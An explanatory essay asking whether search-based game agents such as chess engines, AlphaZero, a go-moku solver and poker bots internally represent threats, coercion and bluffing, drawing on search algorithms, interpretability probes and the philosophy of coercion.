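# Do Search-Based Agents Represent Threats and Coercion, or Only Their Consequences?

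## How search-based agents choose moves

A search-based agent chooses its actions by exploring possible futures and comparing its evaluations of them. Chess engines are the oldest and best-studied example. People tend to describe these agents as they describe each other, saying that an engine threatens, bluffs or sets a trap, but the program may contain nothing that corresponds to those words.

Suppose Black's king stands on g8 behind three unmoved pawns, nothing guards Black's back rank, and an engine playing White moves a rook to the open e-file. A commentator says that White threatens mate on e8, meaning that White will give mate next turn unless Black responds. The engine chose the move by listing the legal moves, calculating a number for each that rates White's prospects, and picking the move with the highest number, perhaps +0.4. The commentator correctly predicts what happens if Black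 plays carelessly, but the same prediction would hold for any program strong enough to find the rook move, so strong play alone doesn't show that "threat" also describes something inside the engine. Showing that would require finding an internal state that is present when White has a threat and absent when White doesn't, and then showing that the rest of the program uses it.

Kim, Goh and colleagues (2024), in *Bridging the Gap between Expert and Language Models*, had GPT-4o comment on chess moves and asked five experienced players to rate the comments. On a scale from 0 to 1, the comments scored 0.36 for correctness, and 0.43 when GPT-4o also had an engine's numerical evaluations. When the researchers added scores for concepts such as king safety, which they had extracted from a chess network, correctness rose to 0.60, close to the 0.62 for comments written by people. Their method also gave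 GPT-4o a list of the attacks on the board, so the concepts may not account for all of the improvement. Still, the evaluations alone improved the comments only slightly, and the researchers were able to extract concepts closer to a commentator's vocabulary from the network.

### Minimax and the evaluation function

A game tree starts from the current position. Each legal move leads to a new position, each reply branches again, and so on to the end of the game. Shannon (1950), in *Programming a Computer for Playing Chess*, estimated that a typical position has about 30 legal moves, so one move and one reply give roughly a thousand continuations, and a 40-move game gives about 10^120. A machine that checked one continuation every microsecond would need more than 10^90 years to choose its first move.

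So the program has to stop early and estimate. The estimate comes from an evaluation function, a rule or network that gives a position a number saying how good it is for a player. Shannon's illustrative version is mostly a count of material:

f(P) = Σ wᵢ · (nᵢ − nᵢ′)

For each kind of item i, White has nᵢ, Black has nᵢ′, and the weight wᵢ is the value of one. A queen is worth 9 points, a rook 5, a bishop or knight 3, and a pawn 1. Each doubled, backward or isolated pawn subtracts half a point from its owner's score, and each available move adds a tenth of a point. The king is worth 200 so that losing it outweighs everything else on the board.

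Minimax combines these estimates by working backwards through the tree. In Shannon's small example, White has three moves and Black has three replies to each, so the program evaluates nine final positions. It assumes that Black, who wants a low number, will pick the lowest in each group of three, which leaves White's moves worth +1, −7 and −6. White wants a high number and plays the move worth +1. The minimax value, here +1, is the evaluation a player can secure within the searched depth if the opponent always replies best. A deeper search adds more alternating rounds of maximizing and minimizing. In the rook example, the line where Black overlooks the mate has an enormous value for White, but minimax discards it at the minimizing step because Black has better replies.

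Alpha-beta pruning skips replies that can no longer affect the choice. For example, if White already has a move worth 3, and Black has a reply that limits another move to at most 2, the program ignores Black's remaining replies to that move. The textbook *Learning to Play* (2026) explains that the search returns the same minimax value as a full search would.

Shannon's evaluation function gives meaningless scores in the middle of an exchange. If White has just captured a queen and Black is about to recapture, the function counts White as a queen ahead, though the lead will last only one move. One could add terms to the evaluation for exchanges in progress, but Shannon preferred to continue the search until the position was quiet. He also left discovered checks, forks and many pins out of the evaluation, because examining specific variations accounts for them better. This design was still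 in use decades later. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert et al., 2017) describes Stockfish, the 2016 computer chess champion, as adding up weighted hand-written features and running a special search through unresolved captures and checks before using the sum. An engine of this type can execute a fork without having a term for forks in its evaluation.

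### How AlphaZero searches and learns

AlphaZero, the program that Silver and colleagues introduced in that paper, learned chess, shogi and Go by playing against itself, starting from nothing but the rules. It replaces the hand-written evaluation with a neural network:

(p, v) = f(s)

The input s is the position. The output p gives a probability for each move, and v predicts the result of the game. Earlier versions of DeepMind's Go program used a policy network to propose moves and a separate value network to predict the winner. DeepMind (2017) merged them into one network in AlphaGo Zero, AlphaZero's immediate predecessor, but the old names are still convenient for the two parts.

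AlphaZero also replaces alpha-beta with Monte Carlo tree search, which grows the tree one simulation at a time. Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, give the selection rule for AlphaGo Zero, and AlphaZero inherited it. Starting from the current position, the program repeatedly follows the move a with the highest

Q(s, a) + U(s, a), where U(s, a) = c · P(s, a) · √(Σ N(s, b)) / (1 + N(s, a))

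Q is the average value of the positions that earlier simulations reached through this move. P is the prior, the probability that the policy network gave the move before any search. N is the number of visits, the sum runs over all moves b from the position, and c is a constant that sets how much the search explores. The bonus U is proportional to the prior and shrinks as the number of visits to the move grows.

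Suppose c is 1 and two moves have the same average value. Move A has a prior of 0.6 and 90 visits, and move B has a prior of 0.1 and 9 visits. The bonus is about 0.066 for A and 0.099 for B, so B gets the next simulation even though the policy network gave it one-sixth of A's probability. A would get the simulation instead if its average value were more than about 0.034 higher than B's. As the search continues, its choices depend less on the priors and more on the average values.

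When a simulation reaches a position that is not yet in the tree, the network evaluates it once. The program adds the position to the tree, with priors for its moves, and passes the value v back up the path to update the visit counts and averages. In training, AlphaZero ran 800 simulations per move and chose moves in proportion to their visits, while in matches it played the most-visited move. A move's value is an average over the positions below it, whereas alpha-beta computes a strict minimax. The network makes each evaluation slow but the search selective. In chess, AlphaZero examined about 80,000 positions per second, compared with Stockfish's 70 million.

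Training then uses the search to improve the network. For each position from self-play, the program stores the search probabilities π, which it derives from the visit counts, and the eventual result z. It adjusts the network to reduce the loss

l = (z − v)² − π · log p + c‖θ‖²

The first term moves the predicted result closer to the real one. The second is smallest when p equals π, so it trains the policy network to reproduce in one pass the move preferences that search needed hundreds of simulations to find. The third only discourages large weights (its c is a different constant from the one in the selection rule). The next round of search then starts from better priors and finds better moves, which gives the network a better target.

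Training moves results of search into the network. Suppose the simulations show that an innocent-looking rook move wins because it prepares mate. The search visits that move more often, and training raises its prior, both in that position and in others that the network treats as similar. The tree disappears after the move, so the network can retain only what it can compute from the board. McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2021) similarly say in *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero* that the loss indirectly pushes the policy network to predict the consequences of its actions.

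The ratings in the AlphaGo Zero paper give some idea of how much the network learns from search. When the final network played its highest-probability move without searching, it reached an Elo rating of 3,055, close to the 3,144 of AlphaGo Fan, the full search program that beat the European Go champion in 2015. With search, AlphaGo Zero reached 5,185, on a scale where a 200-point gap means the stronger player wins about 75% of the time. Search evidently still found a lot that the network had not learned. The ratings don't show what form the learned knowledge takes. It could be something like a concept of a threat, or a large collection of board patterns that happen to go with good moves.

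### Three places a concept could sit

A concept of threat could be in the hand-written evaluation, the search tree or the learned network, and the evidence is quite different for each.

The hand-written evaluation seems the easiest place to check, because one can read the code. Stockfish's evaluation file from 2020, which Debian hosts, contains a function called threats(). It finds enemy pieces that are under attack and poorly defended, and adds bonuses with names like Hanging and ThreatBySafePawn. The latter is worth 173 internal units in the middlegame for each enemy piece, other than a pawn, that a safe pawn attacks. If the other terms already make the position lopsided enough, the code skips threats() to save time. Otherwise, it adds the function's result to the scores for mobility, king safety and everything else, and the search receives only the total. A separate debugging mode prints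 a table with a row for threats, but only for human readers. The evaluation therefore tracks something like threats, at least some of the time, but the search can't distinguish a bonus for a threat from an equal bonus for a well-placed knight.

The Stockfish developers removed the hand-written evaluation in version 16.1, in 2024, and left evaluation to neural networks. The word "threat" returned in 2026, when they added "Threat Inputs" to the network in version 18. The programmers' summary, reproduced in Next Chess Move's *Dev Builds » 20251112-0949* (2025), describes the inputs as pairs of pieces in which the first attacks the square where the second stands, though they call this summary extremely simplified. This is much less than a commentator means by a threat. A queen attacking a well-defended pawn would count, even though capturing the pawn would lose the queen. The inputs give the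 network attack relations that it would otherwise have to work out from the placement of the pieces. In version 19, the developers removed threat features that they judged redundant.

The search tree holds the actual lines of play. In the rook example, it may well contain the line in which Black does nothing useful and White gives mate, and a human inspecting the tree could identify that line as the threat. But the program stores moves, values and visit counts or bounds, with nothing to distinguish this line from thousands of others. Under alpha-beta, the line a commentator would cite may not be in the tree, because the program abandons a move once it finds an adequate refutation, which need not be the most instructive one.

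Shannon described a more explicit alternative, an imagined program in which every position comes with an analysis of its tactics. The analysis might record, for example, that a White rook cannot leave the back rank "because of a threatened mate on c1". Other routines would use this record to suggest moves worth investigating. This is a very clear case of a represented threat, because the threat has its own entry and the entry changes what the program does next. Shannon thought such a program would be much more efficient, but writing it would require a formidable analysis of the game, which ordinary minimax does not need.

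The learned network is the hardest part to inspect and probably the most interesting. McGrath and colleagues argue that an AlphaZero-style network has to compute some things that Stockfish's old evaluation could leave to search. Stockfish searches to the end of a sequence of captures before it evaluates. AlphaZero's simulations can stop halfway through one, and the network must then evaluate a position in which a queen is about to be captured. To do this, it needs at least minimal look-ahead, meaning computation about future moves inside the network itself. This reverses Shannon's division of labour, because the evaluation has to account for what the search leaves unresolved.

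The AlphaZero network that McGrath and colleagues studied has 20 blocks of layers, and each block outputs 16,384 activations, the numbers a neural network computes internally for a given input. Nobody has labelled these activations with the concepts they represent. To look for a concept, researchers train a concept probe, a simple classifier or regression that predicts the concept from the activations. To test whether the network uses what the probe has found, they perform an intervention, a deliberate change to the activations, and check whether the output changes. A probe can find a concept that the network doesn't use. For example, a probe for "White can capture the queen" may succeed because the network computes exactly that, or because it computes something else that nearly always accompanies it, and McGrath and colleagues acknowledge that researchers cannot tell which from a probe alone.

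## What a threat is in a board game, and how search responds to it

To look for threats inside an engine, one needs a definition that doesn't depend on a commentator's judgement. Players already have an informal one. A post on Lichess, the chess website, describes a threat as a move that would bring a serious advantage if the same player could move again without a response. This suggests a way to put a number on it. If V is the value of a position to the player making the move m, the size of the board threat that m creates is

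T(m) = V(m, then the opponent passes) − V(m, then the opponent's best reply)

In the rook example, White gives mate if Black passes, which is worth about +200 using Shannon's value for a king. If Black replies well, the position is worth +0.4 to White, so the size of the threat is the difference, almost 200. This calculation doesn't require White to commit to anything. A coercive threat is a conditional commitment to harm someone unless they comply, so it needs a different definition.

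Chess doesn't allow passing, but a program can change whose turn it is. Beal (1999), in *The Nature of Minimax Search*, calls this a null move and notes that it would be a poor choice in the overwhelming majority of positions. A free turn is therefore nearly always worth something, so most moves have a T somewhat above zero, and one needs a cutoff to separate threats from ordinary useful moves. T also depends on how far ahead V looks. If a plan wins a piece in five moves, T won't include that gain when the program searches only two. T is undefined after a check, because a null move isn't allowed when the king is in check. One could allow it and let the other side capture the king, but then even a pointless check would count as a threat of about 200 points.

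Zugzwang is a better test of the definition. A player in zugzwang would like to pass but has to move, and every move worsens their position. Suppose White has a king on e6 and has just advanced a pawn to d7, and Black has only a king, on d8. Black's one legal move is to c7, after which White's king goes to e7 and the pawn promotes. If Black could pass, White would have to either abandon the pawn or stalemate the king, and both are draws. If a draw is worth 0 and a new queen is worth 9, the size of the threat is 0 − 9 = −9.

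The negative sign seems right. A threat works because of what happens if the opponent does nothing, but White's pawn move wins because Black has to move. In Go, where passing is legal, T is never negative, since the best reply is always at least as good as a pass.

### One tree worked through

Suppose White can play either a knight move, N, that prepares to fork Black's king and rook next turn, or a quiet move elsewhere. The values below are in pawns, from White's point of view.

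| White's move | Black's reply | Value |
|---|---|---|
| N | Ignore the fork | +5.0 |
| N | Counterattack | +1.1 |
| N | Defend | +0.3 |
| Quiet move | Best reply | +0.2 |

Black picks the lowest value after N, which is +0.3. White prefers this to the quiet move's +0.2, so minimax plays N. If ignoring the fork is about as useful to Black as a pass, the size of the threat is 5.0 − 0.3 = 4.7. The program never does this subtraction. It would play the same move, with the same value, if ignoring the fork were worth +0.9 or +50, because the choice depends only on Black doing better by defending. White gains 0.1 by playing N instead of the quiet move, and one can't work out the 4.7 from that.

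With alpha-beta pruning, a person reading the tree afterwards might not be able to do the subtraction either. Suppose the program has already searched the quiet move and now examines the replies to N, starting with the defence, which holds White to +0.3. When it turns to ignoring the fork, it only has to check whether White gets at least +0.3. If the first continuation it tries wins a pawn and scores +1.4, it stops, because Black already has a better reply. The recorded +1.4 is only a lower bound, and the program may never have examined the fork. Subtracting the recorded values would then give 1.1 instead of 4.7.

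If the program had first searched the reply that ignores the fork, it would have had no such limit and would have calculated the full +5.0. But engines try to search strong replies first because this produces more cutoffs, so the better an engine predicts the best defence, the less it calculates about what it was threatening.

### Null-move search

Programmers eventually added passing to the search, mainly to save time. *Verified Null-Move Pruning* (David-Tabibi and Netanyahu, 2002) states the assumption behind the method, which is that doing nothing is never the best choice in chess, even if it were legal. At each position, the program lets the side to move pass and searches the result less deeply than usual, typically by two or three plies (a ply is one move by one player). The score is a lower bound on what that side can achieve with a real move. If passing is good enough to refute the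 opponent's last move, the program stops searching that line.

In the worked tree, the knight move N is no better than the quiet move if Black can hold White to +0.2. The program first lets Black pass. White then forks, and the score is far above +0.2, so the program examines Black's real replies. If N had threatened nothing, passing might have held White to +0.2, and the program would have dropped N without examining those replies.

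The null-move test responds to forks, mates, promotions and anything else that punishes a pass, without a description of any of them. But the program uses the result only when there is no threat. When the opponent is threatening something, the pass scores below the range of interest, and David-Tabibi and Netanyahu say that such a score contributes nothing to the search. The program also usually checks only whether the score reaches the cutoff, so it doesn't measure how large the threat is.

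In *Variable Depth Search*, Marsland and Björnsson tested null moves in a Chinese chess program. At a depth of eight plies, the program took 10.5 times as long without null moves, and it solved 64% of the test positions either way.

Beal built a search around passing. The program takes the value of its own pass as the score to beat. It then tries a move and lets the opponent pass. If the result doesn't beat that score, the program drops the move. Otherwise, it examines the opponent's real replies. With an evaluation that only counts material, this produces a search of captures. Beal then applied the method again, using the capture search as the evaluation. This second search picked out checks, attacks on pieces, defences and blocks, on average about four moves per position out of roughly 35 legal ones.

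Beal's program solved 276 of 300 tactical puzzles. Belle, one of the strongest brute-force programs of its time, had solved 273, and Beal's program could match Belle's score with about one-fifteenth of the effort. Beal had to add a way to recognise checkmate, but nothing in the program describes an attack or a defence. The search concentrates on threats because it grows only where passing would hurt the side to move. This is fairly strong evidence that behaviour can look organised around threats without a catalogue of them.

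Null-move search can give wrong results in zugzwang. In the pawn ending above, Black would draw by passing, so the program would conclude that Black is safe even though Black's only legal move loses. Many programs therefore turn null moves off in such endings. Heinz (1999), in *Search Engine*, keeps them on in the program DarkThought until one side has only its king and pawns left, because the extra depth outweighs the occasional error.

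David-Tabibi and Netanyahu proposed a check instead. When a pass scores high enough for a cutoff, their program still searches the real moves, but one ply less deeply. If no real move does as well as the pass, the program treats the position as zugzwang and searches again at full depth. This comes close to computing the sign of T, because the program checks whether a pass scores higher than the best real move.

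With the same depth reduction of three plies, verified null-move pruning solved 431 of 434 mate-in-four problems, while the standard version solved 379. The researchers had removed positions in which either side had only a king and pawns, so most of the improvement probably came from catching threats that the shallow search had missed, rather than from handling zugzwang. According to the Chess Programming Wiki's *Null Move Pruning* page, Robert Hyatt later tested many variations in the engine Crafty and found no benefit, and Marco Costalba, a Stockfish developer, said that verification has almost nothing to do with zugzwang.

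### Engines that record the threat

Some programmers kept the score that null-move pruning discards. Beal mentions a 1983 program, Merlin, that used null moves to find threats, and the Chess Programming Wiki's *Mate Threat Extensions* page reports that the team behind Deep Thought, the predecessor of Deep Blue, did so before 1990. Engines commonly respond to a threat with an extension, which means searching a line deeper than the normal limit. If passing would allow mate, the program searches deeper so that a few delaying moves don't keep it from finding the mate.

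Kreuzer, in *Slow Chess Blitz*, extends the search when the opponent could give mate in one after a pass (a null move). This adds relatively little computation, because most replies don't stop the mate and the program refutes them immediately. jesper_nielsen, in *null move threat extension*, tried extending the search after every null move that led to a mate score, but the search tree exploded, so the programmer went back to mate in one. The extension is limited to this narrow kind of threat to save computation, although the underlying test would work for longer mates too.

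Chrilly Donninger's version, described on the same wiki page, also covers threats to win material. Near the end of the search, the program compares the static evaluation with the score after a pass, called the null-move score. If the evaluation is high enough for a cutoff, but the null-move score is too low even after adding a margin such as the value of a bishop, the program searches one ply deeper. Heinz noticed a mistake in Donninger's original article, which specified the minimal range of scores for the null-move search. The search has to use the full range, because measuring the size of a threat requires a score that alpha-beta is designed to avoid calculating.

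Other engines store the threat itself. In BubbaTough's *Threat Move*, a discussion on the programmers' forum TalkChess, H. G. Muller describes an engine that records a threat when a pass scores more than half a pawn below the current evaluation. It stores the square where the punishing move lands, and when it later sorts the quiet moves, it looks for ones that leave that square. Another programmer in the discussion uses such records mainly to decide which moves to prune, reduce or extend. The Chess Programming Wiki's *Botvinnik-Markoff Extension* page describes a program that treats a threat as serious and searches deeper if the same threat move punishes a pass at two successive turns of the same player.

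These records resemble the tactical analysis that Shannon imagined, since the threat has its own entry and other parts of the program use it. They are also general, because any strong enough reply to a pass counts as a threat. The Chess Programming Wiki's *Threat Move* page defines a threat move as one that refutes a null move (a pass) by a considerable margin.

However, the stored move isn't always the one a player would call the threat. Muller, in *Threat detection*, considers a rook capturing a rook, a knight recapturing, and a queen then taking the knight. The queen's capture is only a recapture, so Muller proposes never to record a capture of the piece that has just moved. The program then records the first rook capture as the threat. A search can also stop at the first adequate punishment it finds, so if White threatens both a fork and a mate, the record may contain only one of them.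 Marsland and Björnsson mention that a program could use null moves to generate a short list of the opponent's threats, and then first try moves that counter them.

The records help the defender. In the worked tree, the program would record White's fork while considering Black's replies to N. When it returns to White's choice between N and the quiet move, it compares +0.3 with +0.2, as before. An engine of this kind represents the threats it must answer and uses that representation to search better, but it doesn't choose a move because the move creates a threat. Even the defensive use doesn't help every engine. BubbaTough, who started the discussion, had experimented a little with threat moves without success.

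### Threat-space search in go-moku

Go-moku programs offer a clearer case. Two players take turns placing stones on a 15 × 15 board, and the first to get five in a row wins. A player who has four stones in a line of five squares, with the fifth empty, threatens to win next turn, so the opponent must fill that square. A player with an open three threatens to make a straight four, a row of four with an empty square at each end, which the opponent can no longer stop. Winning against good defence takes a double threat, usually after a long series of single threats.

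*Go-Moku and Threat-Space Search* (Allis, van den Herik and Huntjens) shows why ordinary search handles threats badly. In one position, Black can make a four in 16 places scattered around the edges of the board. There are about 10 million ways to play eight of these threats in a row, and none of them helps Black win. Human players recognise this immediately, whereas a conventional program has to work through the combinations.

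Their program, Victoria, searches over threats instead of positions. Each threat has a record with three parts:

- the gain square, where the attacker plays
- the cost squares, where the defender can respond
- the rest squares, which contain the other stones that the threat needs.

Threat A depends on threat B if one of A's rest squares is B's gain square, meaning that A uses the stone B adds. After B, Victoria searches only threats that depend on B, so it doesn't search combinations of unrelated fours in different corners. It can combine independent threats later if their gain squares lie close together on a line. Victoria also lets the defender occupy all the cost squares at once. If the attack still works, the defender's choice among them doesn't matter. When Victoria finds a candidate sequence, it checks whether a counterattack refutes it.

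This search needed 24 nodes in a position that resembled the one with 16 loose fours but contained a real win. Allis and colleagues compared Victoria with Polygon, a conventional program, on 12 test positions. Victoria solved nine of them, and on those it examined between 3.2 and 87 times fewer nodes than a version of Polygon with comparable knowledge. It missed the other three because giving the defender every reply at once sometimes stops an attack that would beat each reply separately. The tournament version used a second search method to find those wins.

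The method described so far recognises only certain patterns of stones. This is less restrictive than it would be in chess, because every win in go-moku is a line of five. But some moves, which Allis and colleagues call hidden threats, prepare a win without yet making a three or a four. To find them, Victoria plays a candidate move for Black, has White pass, and runs threat-space search to see whether Black now has a winning sequence. If so, Victoria uses the sequence to identify the White moves that could interfere with it, which usually cuts White's options from more than 200 to between 10 and 50.

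Allis and colleagues used these methods to prove that the first player can force a win in go-moku. The solution tree for the unrestricted version has 138,790 positions and a depth of 35 plies.

The record is about as explicit a representation of a threat as one could ask for. It contains what the attacker gains and what the defender must do, and other routines use it to build attacks and choose defences. Unlike the chess engines above, Victoria makes moves because they threaten something. The concept came from the programmers, though, and the patterns are useless outside games of this type, so only the pass would carry over to chess.

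### Stockfish's threats term and threat inputs

The hand-written threats term in Stockfish's evaluation, which existed in version 8 and in the 2020 file described earlier, adds bonuses for attacks already on the board, without using a pass. It takes little computation, but it can miss threats that T captures and reward attacks that T does not count. In the rook example, White threatens mate on e8 without attacking any piece, so none of the bonuses for attacked pieces applies. The same is true of the knight that is one move away from a fork. The term may also add a bonus when the attacking piece cannot capture without exposing its own king, even though the other side would lose nothing by passing.

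Programming convenience partly determines what the threat term counts. Discussing an older version in *Stockfish*, Sven quotes Costalba's explanation that a queen's attacks through another piece count towards mobility but not towards threats. Sven also reports that an error in setting up the table of threat bonuses left a queen entry without effect. The term is probably best seen as a collection of useful warning signs. McGrath and colleagues later used the Stockfish 8 version as a target for probes, and a network that matched it perfectly would be tracking those signs rather than threats in the sense of T.

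The threat inputs of the newer networks supply some of the same information. The developers added them to Stockfish's development version on 12 November 2025. According to Stockfish's announcement of version 18, the inputs let the engine register more naturally which pieces are under threat and make its evaluations more accurate. *Stockfish TI is coming* (Rucsandescu, 2025) explains that the inputs cover defences as well as attacks on enemy pieces, so a rook guarding its own pawn would also count.

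The test results on Next Chess Move show a real but modest gain. In games at a long time control, the new network won 7,417, lost 7,110 and drew 13,349 against the old one, a gain of about 4 Elo points. The gain was about 2 points with less time per move and about 7 with much more. A separate match on ARM processors gave 13.9. These are rough estimates, especially as the developers stop most such tests once the evidence is strong enough. The much larger gains for whole releases, up to 46 points for Stockfish 18 and up to 44 for Stockfish 19, also include changes to the search and the training, so they are weak evidence about the effect of threat inputs.

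The threat inputs slow the engine down, which offsets part of their benefit. The programmer sscg13, who submitted the Stockfish change, points out in a discussion with Munn (2026), in *Threat inputs and engine eval stability*, that the slowdown is a fixed amount, so the inputs are only worthwhile in large networks. They still help overall, which suggests that attack relations are useful for evaluating positions and that the earlier networks didn't reconstruct them perfectly from the placement of the pieces.

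It doesn't follow that the network represents threats in general. Its inputs don't take a pass or a reply into account, and until the fork in the worked tree is on the board, none of them connects the knight to the king or the rook. The network could still combine its inputs into a representation of the coming fork, but finding out would require examining its activations.

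## Coercion, bluffing and extortion without a label for them

When White threatens mate on e8, White wants to give mate, will do so if Black allows it, and isn't asking Black for anything. A blackmailer with compromising photographs, by contrast, would much rather take the money and never publish, because publishing earns nothing and could lead to prison. The photographs are valuable only because the victim believes the blackmailer might publish them anyway.

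### Threats, warnings and offers

*The Strategy of Conflict* (Schelling, 1960), an early and influential work on bargaining and deterrence, defines a threat as a statement that the threatener will respond to a certain act with something they would "manifestly prefer not to do" when the time came. Once the victim has refused, carrying out the threat only leaves the threatener worse off, so threateners have to commit themselves in advance, or appear to. They can stake their reputation on the threat, sign a contract with a third party, or hand the decision to an agent whose pay depends on carrying it out. A driver who wants the right of way, for example, can go too fast to stop in time. If the commitment is convincing, the other side gives in and neither side is harmed by the punishment.

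Schelling distinguishes threats from warnings. A landowner who tells a trespasser "I'll shoot" is making a threat, but one who says "I'll call the police" is only passing on true information, because the landowner has a reason to call anyway. By this standard, a threat on the chessboard is much closer to a warning, since White has good reason to give mate anyway.

Robert Nozick's 1969 essay "Coercion", which shaped most later philosophy on the subject, pays more attention to the victim. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Coercion* gives a simplified version of his conditions. A person P coerces a person Q into not doing A if

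- P aims to keep Q from choosing A
- P tells Q that if Q does A, P will bring about a consequence that makes A less attractive than not doing it
- Q finds this credible
- Q doesn't do A, partly to make that consequence less likely.

The last condition means that coercion has to succeed. If Q does A anyway, P has only attempted coercion. Most philosophers seem to accept this, although the same behaviour by P may then count as coercion or not depending on how Q responds. We therefore couldn't establish that a program had coerced someone by inspecting the program alone.

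A course handout, *Coercion* (2026), describes Nozick's cases of an employer who announces that the business will close if the workers vote for a union. An employer who would rather stay open even if the union won, but commits to closing in order to influence the vote, is making a threat. An employer who would close after a union win anyway, and only wants the workers to know, is giving a warning. The hard case is an employer who would close after a union win anyway but announces it to influence the vote. Nozick leans towards calling this a warning, because the employer didn't choose to close in order to make voting for the union worse for the workers.

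This condition is about reasons, so applying it to a program requires a stand-in for the program's reason for a move. A rough test is whether the program would still choose the punishment if the other player's behaviour didn't depend on the punishment.

A threat must also make the victim worse off than some baseline, and the same words can be a threat or an offer depending on that baseline. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that a robber and a pharmaceutical company could both propose "your money or your life". The robber's victim would normally keep both, while the company's customer would normally have no medicine.

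Nozick's baseline was the normal or expected course of events, but his own example of a slave owner shows the difficulty. The owner regularly beats a slave and one day proposes to skip the beating if the slave performs some task. This is an offer compared with what the slave can expect, but a threat compared with how anyone ought to treat another person. When the two baselines give different results, Nozick uses the one the recipient prefers, which makes the proposal a threat.

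Other philosophers have proposed different baselines:

- Michael Gorr relies on the recipient's preferences in every case. But most people would prefer free electricity, so a company that cuts off customers for not paying would be coercing them.
- Alan Wertheimer asks whether the proposal would leave the recipient worse off than they ought to be. He adds that a threat coerces only if the recipient has no reasonable choice but to give in.
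- David Zimmerman asks what the recipient could have had without the proposer's interference. If an employer offers a pittance to someone stranded on an island, this may be an ordinary offer, but Zimmerman calls it coercive if the employer has also been preventing anyone from building boats.

Another handout from the same course, also titled *Coercion* (2026), presents Harry Frankfurt's objection to Nozick that a merchant who raises prices makes customers worse off than before without threatening them. Wertheimer's approach seems to handle both the merchant and the slave owner best, but it makes coercion depend on what people are entitled to, which a table of payoffs doesn't show.

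An agent that maximises a number doesn't need any of these baselines. Suppose the target of a proposal gets 0 for complying and −10 for refusing. Adding 10 to both payoffs gives the target 10 for complying and 0 for refusing. An observer would probably call the first proposal a threat and the second an offer. The target's best choice is the same in both cases, and so is the proposer's if its own payoffs haven't changed. The calculation uses the difference of 10 and doesn't mark either outcome as a harm.

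### Why chess leaves no room for coercion

Chess is a zero-sum game for two players, which means that whatever one player gains, the other loses. Suppose White wanted to coerce Black. There are three outcomes to compare, each with a payoff to White:

- c, if Black complies with White's demand
- h, if Black refuses and White carries out the threat
- r, if Black refuses and White simply plays the best reply.

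For this to be a threat in Schelling's sense, White must prefer not to carry it out, so h < r. For the threat to work, Black must prefer complying to being punished. Black's payoff is the negative of White's, so c < h. Then c < r, which means White does better if Black refuses and goes unpunished than if Black complies, and White has no demand worth making.

Coercion needs an outcome that both sides want to avoid, and a game of pure conflict has none. Schelling notes that side payments or the power to do damage outside the game would change this. If a chess player can bribe an opponent to lose, for example, the game is no longer one of pure conflict. Schelling also points out that a rational player with full information never gains from moving first in a zero-sum game, whereas in a game of mixed interests, committing first and letting the other side know can be a great advantage.

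Even a perfect concept of coercion would be useless to an engine playing chess. Research on chess networks can provide evidence about board threats, but it can't show whether a network would represent a coercive threat in a game where one was useful.

### How a search can find a threat

A search-based agent may be unable to make a threat work even in games where both sides have something to lose. A small game modelled on one of Schelling's shows why. Column first chooses I or II, then Row replies with i or ii.

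| Row's reply | After Column plays I | After Column plays II |
|---|---|---|
| i | Row 1, Column 2 | Row 2, Column 1 |
| ii | Row 0, Column 0 | Row 0, Column 0 |

Row would like Column to play II, and could threaten to answer I with ii, which would leave both with nothing. But suppose both players are programs that search the tree and pick the best move at each turn. If Column plays I, Row's program gets 1 from i and 0 from ii, so it plays i. Column's program predicts this, so it plays I despite the threat and gets 2.

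Now suppose Row has an earlier move that binds it to answer I with ii. If Row makes that move, Column gets 0 for playing I and 1 for playing II, so Column plays II and Row gets 2. Row's program searches this larger tree and finds that binding is worth 2 and not binding is worth 1. It picks binding because 2 is more than 1, by the same rule it uses for any other move.

Row has committed itself to a response it would prefer not to make, in order to change what Column does. This is a threat by Schelling's definition, and an observer would call it one, but the program has stored only the moves and their values.

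Schelling noticed something similar in game theory. One can write out a game with threats and promises in normal form, a large table with a row or column for every complete strategy, and solve it by repeatedly deleting strategies that do worse than others. The solution includes the threat, but Schelling complained that the tactics "have all disappeared by the time the game is in normal form". He wanted a theory that kept them visible. An optimiser can reach the same solution from the payoffs without identifying the tactics.

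A coercive agent therefore needs something that makes it carry out its threats. This can be a binding move, as here, or a strategy that the agent doesn't revise during play, or a long series of rounds in which punishing now brings higher rewards later.

### Bluffing in poker

Two-player poker is also zero-sum, so a bluff isn't coercion in this sense. But bluffing is the best-understood case of a program doing something people describe in psychological terms. Brown and Sandholm (2019), who built the poker program Pluribus, write that the foundational papers on game theory already used poker as an illustration, because no other popular game captures hidden information as well.

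Harold Kuhn published a version of poker in 1950 that is small enough to solve by hand. The deck has a jack, a queen and a king. Each of the two players puts one chip in the pot and receives one card. If the first player checks, which means declining to bet, the second player can also check, and the higher card wins the two chips. The second player can instead bet one more chip. The first player must then either fold and lose the pot, or call by matching the bet, in which case the players compare cards.

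If the first player holds the queen, the second player is equally likely to have the king or the jack. Say that the second player always bets with the king and bets with the jack with probability b. From this point on, folding costs the first player nothing more. Calling loses one chip against the king and wins three against the jack (the two chips already in the pot and the bet). Calling is therefore better than folding when

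3b − 1 > 0

and worse when the left side is negative. If the second player never bluffs, the first player can always fold the queen, so the king never wins an extra chip from it. If the second player always bluffs, the first player can always call and gains one chip on average. The first player can't take advantage of either choice when 3b − 1 = 0, so the second player should bluff with one jack in three.

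A similar calculation gives the first player's response. Suppose the first player always checks at the start, always calls with the king, and calls with the queen with probability c. A bluff with the jack loses one chip against the king. Against the queen, it wins two chips if the first player folds and loses one if the first player calls, for an average of 2 − 3c. The two cases are equally likely and their payoffs sum to 1 − 3c, so the second player is indifferent about bluffing when the first player calls with the queen one-third of the time.

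A program can find these numbers by playing against itself. The usual method, counterfactual regret minimisation, keeps a running total of how much better each action in each situation would have done than the program's current strategy. The program shifts probability towards actions with high totals. In Kuhn's game, the table's probability of betting after a check approaches 0.33 for a jack and 1 for a king. An observer calls the jack's bet a bluff and the king's bet a value bet, but the table stores both simply as probabilities of betting.

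Pluribus beat professional players in six-player no-limit Texas hold'em in 2019. According to Facebook AI, it taught itself through self-play, without examples or guidance on strategy. *Computers Can Now Bluff Like a Poker Champ. Better, Actually* (Hernandez, 2019) describes a hand in which Pluribus held an ace and a two. It kept betting even though the shared cards didn't improve its hand, then bet its last $6,550. Linus Loeliger, the one remaining opponent, folded a pair of kings that would have won.

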